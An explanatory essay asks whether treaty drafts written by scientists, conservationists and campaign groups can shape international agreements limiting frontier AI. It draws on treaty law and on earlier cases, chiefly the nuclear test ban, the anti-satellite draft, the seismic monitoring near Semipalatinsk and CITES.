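# Can treaty drafts written outside government shape international AI agreements?

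## How a text written outside government can become a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Diplomats negotiate treaties and governments sign them, but people outside government have often written the first version. Scientists, lawyers, conservationists and campaign groups have drafted texts on nuclear tests, anti-satellite weapons, wildlife trade, torture, landmines, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, then sought governments that would use them. An outside draft is a treaty text, or a detailed proposal for one, written by people who do not act for a government.

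Several groups have published draft treaties that would halt or cap work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Governments have also begun to discuss limits, but in much looser terms. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China was on the list of supporters dated 21 September. France followed on 9 November with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which affirms a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe advanced AI. Whether the outside drafts can shape any resulting agreement is an open question,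 and the best evidence comes from older cases.

### From agenda to withdrawal

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a United Nations treaty, sets the rules for how states make, keep and leave treaties. A person can commit a state to a treaty only with "full powers", a document from the state's competent authority, or by holding an office such as head of state or foreign minister. If anyone else tries to commit a state, the act has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards. An outside draft therefore needs a government to take it up, but no rule restricts who may write the text, and a government may propose an outsider's draft unchanged.

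States must first accept that a problem belongs on the international agenda. Outsiders have the most freedom to act at this stage, because they can publish research or run a campaign without a seat at a conference. A draft can be useful here even if its authors expect no state to adopt the wording. Docherty (2020) wrote a briefing paper for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups. The paper presented the campaign's elements for a treaty on autonomous weapons as evidence that such a treaty was feasible and as "a starting point for further discussion", and left the final wording to negotiations.

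Next, a sponsor state puts the draft, or a version of it, before other states. Outsiders can take the draft to several governments, brief officials and help a small foreign ministry with the legal drafting. But they lose control of the text once a state sponsors it, because the sponsor can rewrite it, merge it with other proposals or keep little more than the title.

States then have to agree to negotiate. Their decision, called the negotiating mandate, sets the subject and sometimes the deadline, and governments argue over single words in it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described a Geneva conference in November 2026 at which Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states present settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left the instrument's legal status open. Outsiders can lobby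 governments about a mandate and publish lists of supporters, but they have no part in the decision.

Delegates negotiate the text article by article. Outsiders can circulate alternative wording, supply technical data and speak from the floor, as long as states let them. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which argues for a treaty on autonomous weapons, recounts how Russia and India interrupted a non-governmental group in July 2022, arguing that civil society could not comment on text under debate. Other governments objected, and the chair let the group continue. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm a meeting's rules of procedure unless the other states restricted observers, so the delegates met informally.

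The *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines adoption as the formal act that establishes the form and content of a treaty text. Under the Vienna Convention, all the states that drew up the text must consent to its adoption, except at an international conference. There, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a treaty, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. So treaty law does not require a conference to give every state a veto, though its members can choose to.

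Adopting a treaty's text does not bind any state. In most multilateral treaties, signing it doesn't either, but shows that a state intends to join. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a signatory takes on no positive obligations, though it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state ratifies by depositing a signed instrument with the treaty's official custodian, often the UN Secretary-General, and is bound once the treaty is in force. Between signing and ratifying, it can seek approval at home and pass the necessary laws. There is generally no deadline, so a state may go decades without ratifying a treaty it has signed. A state that never signed can usually accede, which has the same effect as ratification but takes a single step. During these stages, outsiders return to domestic politics, where they can lobby legislators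 and publicise the states that are slow to ratify. They may also have to argue against reservations, the statements by which a state excludes or modifies particular provisions as it joins.

The treaty enters into force on the terms set out in its text. If the text contains no such terms, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. Outside drafters can choose which terms to propose. Requiring a modest number of ratifications lets willing states begin without the reluctant ones, while requiring ratification by named states lets any one of them delay the treaty for the rest. Once in force, the treaty binds its parties, the states that have consented to it.

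A party can withdraw from a treaty as its terms provide, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party can lawfully withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. An outside draft can propose stricter exit terms, such as longer notice or narrower grounds for withdrawal. Once a government has decided to leave, campaigners can do little beyond making withdrawal more politically damaging.

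### The choice of forum

Under the consensus rule, a forum decides only when no state objects. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, distinguish consensus from unanimity because a state can join a consensus while disagreeing with parts of the text, so long as it does not formally object or ask for a vote. In practice the rule gives each state a veto. It also lets governments that share an objector's view keep quiet while one delegation takes the blame. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a standing body for negotiating arms treaties, works by consensus and has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

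The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the consensus forum that matters most to the campaigns on landmines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons. States adopted it in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains general rules, and its prohibitions are in five separate protocols. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide by the UN's disarmament office, explains that any party may propose another protocol. The parties include the states whose weapons are at issue. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties, among them the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The forum has produced law, including a 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons that members adopted before anyone had used them.

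The same procedure has produced much less on autonomous weapons, which members have discussed since 2014. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that at the review conference of November 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing humanitarian law was enough. The conference gave a group of government experts two more years to work on a text and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Members can also use the veto on procedural matters. In March 2022, Russia used up two days of a five-day meeting by refusing to adopt the agenda, as Human Rights Watch recorded.

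If a text is blocked in a forum that requires consensus, its supporters can take it to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt it by vote. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but could not agree to adopt it, so Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it in 1996 with India voting against. Australia and Russia insisted that the move should set no precedent. In 2013, supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional arms, also took their text to the Assembly after Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to it at the final negotiating conference. The Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

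The Assembly can also launch its own negotiation under rules that permit voting. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was adopted this way in 2017, by 122 votes to 1 with 1 abstention, and no nuclear-weapon state took part.

Willing states may instead negotiate a treaty at a separate conference outside the UN. When the CCW's first review conference failed to agree on comprehensive measures against anti-personnel mines, Canada invited governments to a strategy meeting in Ottawa. In September 1997, Norway hosted the diplomatic conference where states agreed on the treaty banning the mines. The conference's rules allowed a two-thirds vote when states could not reach consensus. A similar process outside the UN produced the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions.

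Human Rights Watch says these alternative routes succeeded because participants shared a common purpose, made decisions by voting, set firm deadlines and were open to civil society, and it recommends the same approach for autonomous weapons. This is a persuasive account of how to finish a treaty, but it is weaker on how to bind the states that stayed away, since a majority can adopt a text over a government's objection but cannot make that government join. France complained in 2017 that the nuclear ban would not lead to the dismantling of a single weapon. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that flexible voting rules could plausibly win broad endorsement for some norms of humanitarian law, while measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them. The prospects of an outside draft therefore depend heavily on whether it sets a standard of conduct that many states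 can adopt for themselves or limits a capability that a few states hold.

### Verification

Parties to a treaty use verification to check that others comply. The simplest tool is a declaration, in which each party reports what it holds or does and the others compare the report with whatever else they know. National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other instruments, which work from a distance and do not require another state's permission. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on these instruments and promised not to interfere with each other's. However, few states own good ones, and some activities cannot be detected from outside. A shared network of sensors can give poorer parties the same data as rich ones. On-site inspection, in which outside inspectors visit a place inside a state's territory, can settle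 doubts that remote instruments leave open. Governments resist this tool most readily, because inspectors may see things the treaty does not cover.

Under the Vienna Convention, if one party materially breaches a multilateral treaty, the other parties may suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. These rights are of little use if nobody can establish that a breach took place.

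Weak verification can also lead states to reject a text, or give them a respectable reason to cite when they object for other reasons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member at the 2017 nuclear ban talks, gave inadequate verification as one reason for voting against the treaty. It also cited incompatibility with its NATO obligations, so a stronger inspection chapter would probably not have won its vote.

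### How to judge influence

Outsiders can affect a treaty by writing its text, by creating a demand that governments feel obliged to meet, or by supplying the technical means to make it workable. Treating all three as drafting would overstate the influence of outside drafts. A campaign may put a total ban on the agenda even though diplomats write all of the text, and seismologists may show that states can detect secret explosions but draft none of the treaty.

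A fair test of a draft's influence starts with whether the record shows that a state formally proposed the outside text or a recognisable version of it. If so, comparing the draft with the adopted treaty can show which provisions survived, and whether they were the central obligations or the preamble. Similar wording does not prove that the treaty drew on the draft, since negotiators habitually reuse language that states have accepted before, and an outside author may have borrowed from the same older treaties. The hardest part is judging whether states would probably have acted anyway. Useful evidence includes what governments had proposed before the draft appeared, whether a rival text was in circulation, and whether a crisis or change of leadership better explains the timing. The answer can only be a matter of probability, and participants' memoirs need care because campaigners have reason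 to exaggerate their role and officials have reason to understate it.

Three questions apply to every case. Why did governments take up the outside text? Which states signed and ratified the treaty, and did they include the ones whose conduct it was meant to change? Did the negotiators keep the draft's verification provisions, weaken them, postpone them or leave them out?

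## Scientists and superpower arms control: nuclear tests and anti-satellite weapons

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. The treaty they reached allowed underground tests, largely because they could not agree on how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1962 some private scientists, who did not draft the treaty, proposed a verification system that both superpowers then argued over for months. Two decades later American scientists wrote a complete treaty on anti-satellite weapons, which no government sponsored. Others arranged with Soviet colleagues to install seismometers near the main Soviet test site.

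### The test ban, 1958 to 1963

Radioactive fallout made nuclear testing a public issue. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew, and scientists such as the chemist Linus Pauling warned that more tests would cause more cancer deaths. By the mid-1950s both superpowers saw a need to at least discuss a ban. Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the Soviet Union wanted a ban first and controls afterwards, because it saw inspectors as potential spies, while the United States wanted controls before it signed anything. President Eisenhower proposed that experts work out the technical side. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first objected that a test ban was a political matter, but then agreed.

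The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. Its members were mostly scientists, but their governments had chosen them. They agreed fairly easily that instruments could detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. Underground tests were harder, and the experts had data from only one, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. The only method they accepted for distinguishing explosions from earthquakes was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so every distant station should record an initial upward movement, while an earthquake should produce a downward one at some stations. Background noise can hide that first movement when the signal is weak.

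The size of the monitoring network therefore depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that some 650 stations would be needed to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, which he expected to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to examine the rest, which the Soviet side put at 20 a year and the American side at 100. The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan but did not settle who could order an inspection. The West wanted every unidentified event to lead to one, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

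In January 1959 American negotiators reported that new underground tests in Nevada had changed the picture. More earthquakes resembled small explosions than the experts had assumed, so the recommended network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how scientists from the two sides met late that year and interpreted the same measurements along national lines. The Americans related an explosion's seismic magnitude *M* to its yield *Y*, in kilotons, by the formula

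*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*.

The Soviet experts excluded the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and arrived at

*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

For one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. The difference of about half a magnitude mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that monitors would have to distinguish a one-kiloton test from 25,000 comparable earthquakes a year, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

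Barth found that no Soviet scientist defended the American seismograph and no American criticised it. But experts did not always argue for the conclusion they wanted. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a ban, helped to present the theory that a country could cheat by setting off an explosion in a huge cavern, which would muffle it by a factor of up to 300. Some estimates of how many earthquakes could be mistaken for tests were far too pessimistic. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales say that by the early 1970s the true figure had turned out to be about zero.

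Diplomats meanwhile bargained over a yearly quota of on-site inspections. In 1960 the United States proposed about 20 a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three in 1961, but withdrew its acceptance of inspection that November, after resuming testing in September. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties to an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. One would have banned all tests and required inspections, while the other left out underground tests and contained no control system. The Soviet Union rejected both.

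A few days later, roughly 200 scientists met in London for the tenth Pugwash conference, part of a series of unofficial East-West meetings on disarmament. Some doubted they had anything to add. Brennan (1963), in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, recalled a Soviet physicist telling a smaller meeting the week before that scientists were not qualified to repeat the diplomats' discussions. Three American and three Soviet participants nevertheless issued a joint statement proposing a large network of automatic seismic stations. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Newsletter* (1962) described sealed, unmanned "black boxes" that would record ground movements and periodically go to an international authority, which would check them and analyse the records. Better data from inside a country would let analysts correctly identify more earthquakes, and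 the six scientists expected that the control commission would then "need to request very few on-site inspections".

Khrushchev took up the proposal within the month. In a letter of 28 September (Khrushchev, 1962, *Khrushchev to Kennedy*), he called it "mechanical control without men" and offered two or three stations on the territory of each nuclear state, with others near the borders. He also used the American signatures, telling Kennedy that "the scientists are already in agreement". But when Soviet delegates formally proposed the boxes in November, they presented them as a replacement for on-site inspections, although the scientists had written of very few inspections rather than none.

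Kennedy's advisers saw some merit in the boxes. The diplomat Llewellyn Thompson suggested that the stations could send their readings out by radio, so that the other side would know at once if one stopped working (*Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, Presidential Recordings Digital Edition). Kennedy replied to Khrushchev in October that the Pugwash suggestions were interesting, but that the United States would need many more than two or three stations and a "modest number" of inspections (*Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*). Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, likewise told Parliament that the instruments "would not in themselves dispose of the need for verification" (Hansard, 1962).

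By December Kennedy was distancing his government from the American signatories. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) pointed out that they had spoken as individuals and that none of them was a seismologist. He also objected that the three sites Khrushchev had by then named lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Stations there would help to detect events but would do less to identify them, which was the purpose of the scheme. Khrushchev credited two British scientists with the idea, while Kennedy said his officials had reported it to him as a Soviet proposal. An unofficial statement had led the two leaders to discuss instruments on Soviet soil, but neither government had tested the design beforehand or felt bound by its scientists' signatures.

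The two governments also disagreed about what they had already offered each other. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had spoken of two to four inspections a year. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, insisted that he had never gone below eight to ten. He thought two or three were too few because a government with so small an allowance would always hold one inspection in reserve, and after using one it would face an argument over whether it could use the rest. He also complained that the Soviet offer was for inspections by invitation, while the United States wanted a right to inspect.

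In early 1963 the Western governments reduced their demand to seven inspections a year, against the Soviet offer of three. Khrushchev was told in a message, included in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, that the remaining difference "should not be impossible to resolve". In April the two Western ambassadors in Moscow proposed a total number of inspections to be spread over seven years. The total was believed to be 30, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. This proposal also failed. Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have approved a comprehensive treaty even if the two leaders had agreed on a number.

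On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not also ask for a moratorium on underground tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July. After a last, brief attempt at a comprehensive ban, they adopted the short Western draft of August 1962 almost unchanged. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It has no verification provisions because the parties assumed that national technical means would be enough for the three environments it covers.

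The negotiators had cut the treaty's scope to avoid inspection. Eisenhower had suggested the same trade in April 1959, when he offered to ban only "policeable tests". Khrushchev wrote in September 1962 that a partial ban would create "a kind of illusion" that the arms race was ending while states went on improving their weapons underground. States tested underground about once a week for the next 30 years, more than 1,500 times in all. The US military was another obstacle to a full ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that an extensive underground programme continued, and Kennedy agreed. The Senate then consented to ratification by 80 votes to 19.

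More than 100 states, including the three that had negotiated the treaty, had signed it by the end of 1963. France, which had begun testing in 1960, and China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964, did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years. The scientific objection to a wider ban did not last. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had required in 1963, even though nobody had built the global network.

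### A draft treaty on anti-satellite weapons

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American non-profit, went further in 1983 and published a full treaty text, *A Treaty Limiting Anti-Satellite Weapons*. Both superpowers had developed ground-launched interceptors that could destroy satellites, including those each used to watch the other's missiles. They had held three rounds of talks on these weapons, starting in 1978, without reaching an agreement.

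The Soviet government had also proposed a treaty before the American scientists published theirs. In August 1981 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent the United Nations a draft that would have banned weapons in space. A White House memorandum by Stearman (1981), *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, attributed the proposal to the recent flight of the American space shuttle and said the Soviets sought arms control "when they see us forging ahead". Stearman's explanation is hostile, but the date alone shows that Moscow did not need American scientists to suggest the idea.

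The Union's draft came from a panel that included the physicists Richard Garwin and Kurt Gottfried, both experienced in weapons policy. Each party would promise not to damage, disable or divert another state's satellites, not to station weapons in space that could do so, and not to test such weapons in space or against objects there. The draft did not require either side to scrap its existing ground-based interceptors. This made verification much easier, because radars and telescopes on the ground can detect a test in orbit but not an interceptor hidden in a warehouse. The parties would rely on national technical means and take doubts to a joint commission. As in 1963, the drafters chose obligations that states could check from a distance, although a ban on testing would have left some usable weapons in place.

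Panel members presented the text to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in May 1983. The committee's arms control subcommittee had already held hearings on space weapons in late 1982 and early 1983, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions. The subcommittee's chairman, Larry Pressler, then asked OTA to run a workshop on anti-satellite weapons, which took place in January 1984. But the Reagan administration did not take up the draft.

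In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised that his country would not be the first to put new anti-satellite weapons into space (NZPA-Reuter, *Andropov's space vow cautiously welcomed*). The Soviet government also sent the United Nations a new draft treaty that would have banned any use of force in or from space and any testing or deployment of space-based weapons. It was stricter than the American scientists' text on anti-satellite systems because it required states to destroy the ones they already had, though a ban on possession is harder to check. Both drafts banned testing weapons in space, but the Soviet Union had already made an earlier proposal in 1981, so it is difficult to credit the American scientists with that overlap.

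American scientists soon treated the Soviet text as the better starting point. Garwin and John Pike argued in *Space weapons* (1984) that a ban could be negotiated quickly from the Soviet draft, since Moscow presumably accepted its own terms. The Federation of American Scientists called for a moratorium on tests and a return to talks. Support extended beyond critics of the weapons programme. Physics Today quoted Donald Kerr, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who had written that any anti-satellite weapon posed "a real and symbolic threat" to treaties that protect monitoring satellites. But the administration told Congress in March 1984 that it had found no comprehensive ban that it could verify and that would serve American security.

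Congress had more success in restricting the tests themselves. OTA's chapter *ASAT Arms Control* describes bills on anti-satellite negotiations and weapons in three successive Congresses between 1981 and 1985. Senator Paul Tsongas proposed an amendment to set criteria for testing, and the UMass Lowell Libraries hold its text as *Amendment purpose*. The version enacted in 1983 withheld money for tests against objects in space until the president certified that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate a ban. The Air Force destroyed an old American satellite in a test in September 1985. That December, Congress banned further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from them, and the Air Force gave up the programme in 1988.

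For a few years, the law achieved roughly what the Union's article on testing would have required, without a treaty. But it bound no other country and was easy to undo. No treaty on anti-satellite weapons followed, and China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped Soviet underground nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban, according to *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a press report in Papers Past. The objection about verification gave scientists a specific claim to disprove.

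In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, three of the participants recall that the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov used a conference in Copenhagen, two months after the moratorium began, to propose a non-governmental project to detect nuclear explosions (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), was working on a similar plan. At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, he suggested that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around the two countries' main test sites.

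Velikhov did need permission, and as a close adviser to Gorbachev he was able to get it over a weekend. The two organisations signed on 28 May. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) wanted to show "that verification is not an obstacle to a nuclear test moratorium or ban" (*Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report*, 1986). On 9 July, American seismologists set up the first of three stations near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan (Berger, Brune and colleagues, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*). On the same day the Soviet leadership instructed the foreign ministry to tell Washington that it supported the scientists' agreement (*On building seismic stations*, 1986). The American government did not openly oppose the project, but the Los Angeles Times described the government as sceptical that a test ban would result (*UC San Diego Seismologists*).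 One of the NRDC's directors had enough friends in the administration to speed up the export permits for the seismometers.

The stations stood within about 200 kilometres of the test site, and their permanent instruments lay in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. The team chose seismometers that could record high frequencies, which can reveal a small explosion even during an earthquake. In 1979, a Norwegian station recorded waves from a small Soviet test and a distant earthquake at about the same time. The recording shows the earthquake between 1.2 and 3.2 cycles per second, but the half-kiloton nuclear explosion appears as a sharp peak between 3.2 and 5.2. High-frequency waves fade with distance, so stations close to the site could make better use of them than stations abroad.

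Data from inside the country could also help with a second dispute. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Estimating yield from seismic waves depends on the local rock. Richards and Zavales give a later formula for part of the Semipalatinsk site, *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, and one for Nevada, *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. Under the Semipalatinsk formula, a legal 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would estimate about 470 kilotons and suspect a gross violation. The joint team set off chemical explosions near the sites to measure how well the ground there carried seismic waves.

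The project showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments and scientists near its most secret test site, something it had resisted since the 1950s. It did not fully test a verification system. The Los Angeles Times noted in *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* that the stations had no Soviet tests to record in the early months. Three stations around a known site also provide little evidence about whether a government could hide a test elsewhere in a very large country.

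The effect on American politics came sooner than any effect on diplomacy. Christopher Paine, a congressional staff member who had attended the Moscow workshop, helped Representative Edward Markey with a measure to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The House of Representatives passed it in August 1986, a month after the first station opened. The Senate took six more years, and in October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that imposed a moratorium and required the government to start negotiating a comprehensive ban.

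The result was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which provides for a worldwide network of sensors and for on-site inspections, both of which negotiators had dropped in 1963. The inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force, and nine states whose ratification is required, including the United States, have not ratified it. Von Hippel and colleagues say that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has nevertheless complied with the test ban since 1998. They add that both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small tests, but that no evidence against Russia has been published and the seismic evidence against China is ambiguous.

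### Persuasion or convenience

Historians and participants disagree about how much of this the scientists caused. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that networks of scientists and physicians across the Cold War divide changed Soviet policy from Khrushchev to Gorbachev. According to his publisher's summary, however, many observers think their influence was negligible and give Reagan sole credit for ending the Cold War. A Physics Today review, also titled *Unarmed Forces*, called Evangelista's argument powerful, given that institutions in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) make a strong claim for the NRDC project in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*. The Russian version, *Советско-американский проект*, credits the project with getting stalled test-ban talks moving and achieving what politicians could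 not. Both worked at the institute that supplied the project's Soviet seismologists, so they are hardly neutral.

The sceptics have the better case on the 1962 proposal. Khrushchev changed his position after the Pugwash meeting, first accepting automatic stations, or "black boxes", and then, in December, two or three inspections. But he had already offered three inspections in 1961, and the Cuban missile crisis came between the two steps. The scientists gave him a respectable way to return to an earlier offer. When he found it easier to leave underground tests out of the treaty, the black boxes were dropped too.

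The 1986 project is harder to explain away as a convenience for Gorbachev. He had his own reasons to allow it, since he had stopped testing and wanted the United States to follow. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets of motives "other than just scientific". Yet Gorbachev's moratorium had run for nine months before the Moscow workshop without his government opening the test site. Scientists conceived the project, supplied the equipment and secured both governments' consent, and the House vote followed within weeks. The project's link to the 1996 treaty is weaker. The Soviet Union collapsed before then, which removed much of the American military's reason for testing and might well have brought a moratorium even without the seismometers in Kazakhstan.

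## Trade in endangered species: a draft by a conservation body

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) requires its parties to control imports and exports of listed animals and plants. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) wrote the early drafts, the United States took them up, and states signed the treaty in Washington in 1973. The drafts got much further than the scientists' proposals on nuclear tests and satellites. But IUCN was only partly outside government, because its members include governments and state agencies as well as private groups. At its 1969 assembly, IUCN announced that six more states had joined, including Britain, Canada and India.

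### From Nairobi to Washington

In 1960 an IUCN assembly urged governments to restrict animal imports in line with the export rules of the country of origin. Those rules varied widely and importing governments had no way of knowing them, according to a history by the secretariat of CITES, the treaty that eventually resulted (CITES, 2003). In 1961 Lee Talbot, an American ecologist, discussed poaching with African wildlife officials in Arusha, in what is now Tanzania. In an interview for a US government magazine, he said the officials blamed demand from Europe and the United States (Cassel, 2013). The officials lacked the money and staff to stop well-organised poachers, so Talbot proposed a treaty on trade. IUCN's assembly in Nairobi adopted the idea unanimously in 1963.

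In 1933, nine states signed a convention in London that required trade permits for 42 species, mostly African game. IUCN wanted a permit system that would work worldwide. It produced a first draft in 1964 and sent formal drafts to all UN members in 1967, 1969 and 1971. Reeve notes in *Primary Rules* that IUCN's law centre in Bonn revised the text after comments from 39 governments and 18 non-governmental organisations.

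In December 1969 President Nixon signed an act that barred most imports of species threatened with worldwide extinction. The act also required the secretary of the interior to work through the secretary of state to seek an international meeting where countries would sign a binding convention by 30 June 1971, according to a press release from the US Fish and Wildlife Service (1969). IUCN already had a draft treaty ready.

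They also had a practical reason. In *Protection of Endangered Species*, part of a report on foreign policy, Nixon argued that foreign demand often defeated efforts to protect animals in their home countries. The American law therefore needed "similar controls in other countries" to be fully effective. The United States had already accepted the main burden of a treaty, and it stood to gain if other countries did the same.

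Talbot says he helped get the instruction into the act while advising a congressional committee. In 1970 he joined the White House's environmental council, and he later toured Africa and Europe to seek support for the treaty. His account may overstate his part. A former head of the secretariat recalls in Down To Earth's *World Wildlife Day 2023* (2023) that Congress had held several years of hearings on its wildlife trade law. American import controls might well have come without IUCN, but American officials would have needed to find another draft treaty.

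Governments first endorsed the plan at the UN environment conference in Stockholm in June 1972. The meeting took place in Washington, well after the deadline. It ran from 12 February to 2 March 1973, according to CITES's *Resolution Conf. 16.1*. Eighty countries took part, working from an American revision of the draft.

### Who chooses the species

The hardest question was who would decide which species to cover. IUCN's 1969 assembly received a first proposed list. IUCN explained in *A convention for species threatened by trade* (1972) that by its third draft, it left the choice to the states that joined. Exporting countries would keep control of their wildlife and issue permits for species in decline, and importing countries would refuse goods without a permit. For species close to extinction, both countries would allow trade only for scientific purposes.

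Some conservationists opposed this draft as too weak. IUCN replied that a stronger treaty was possible only "if all nations would agree to it", and that some had already refused. Talbot remembers that Kenya wanted stricter terms, while Britain worried that untrained customs officers could not tell one spotted cat from another. American officials had begun writing identification manuals, which helped answer Britain's objection.

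The final treaty sorts species into three appendices. Appendix I covers species threatened with extinction and bars commercial trade in wild specimens. Appendix II covers species that could become threatened if trade went unregulated. The parties can add or remove species from these two appendices by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Any party can add a species to Appendix III by itself to get other countries' help in controlling exports.

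So neither IUCN nor an exporting country has the final say over the two main lists. A majority can restrict trade in an animal even if the country where it lives objects. That country can exempt itself with a reservation, but will still struggle to sell to parties that apply the rules. The arrangement also let governments agree on a treaty in 1973 without settling every future dispute about species. The appendices now cover about 41,000 species, and the main text has barely changed.

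CITES's *Text of the Convention* also defines trade to include "introduction from the sea", which means bringing into a country specimens taken from waters outside any state's jurisdiction. Parties could therefore regulate landings of whales caught in those waters.

The secretariat counts 21 signatories on 3 March 1973. *Convention to Control the Rare Animal Trade*, an article in the conservation journal Oryx, gives the number as 26 but names only 23. Its list includes large importers, such as the United States, Britain, West Germany and France, and countries rich in wildlife, such as Brazil, South Africa and Thailand, but not Kenya. The article also warned that dealers would hurry to sell rare animals before the ban took effect.

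The treaty needed ratification by any ten states to take effect. The first ten were Canada, Chile, Cyprus, Ecuador, Nigeria, Sweden, Switzerland, Tunisia, the United States and Uruguay, and it entered into force on 1 July 1975. By 2025 it had 185 parties, including the European Union.

### Permits as a form of verification

Each party must name a management authority, which issues permits, and a scientific authority, which advises on the effects of trade. Before an Appendix II specimen leaves a country, the scientific authority must find that the export will not harm the species' survival, and the management authority must be satisfied that the specimen was not obtained illegally. Customs officers in the importing country then check the permit. Appendix I specimens also need an import permit, so both countries must approve the shipment.

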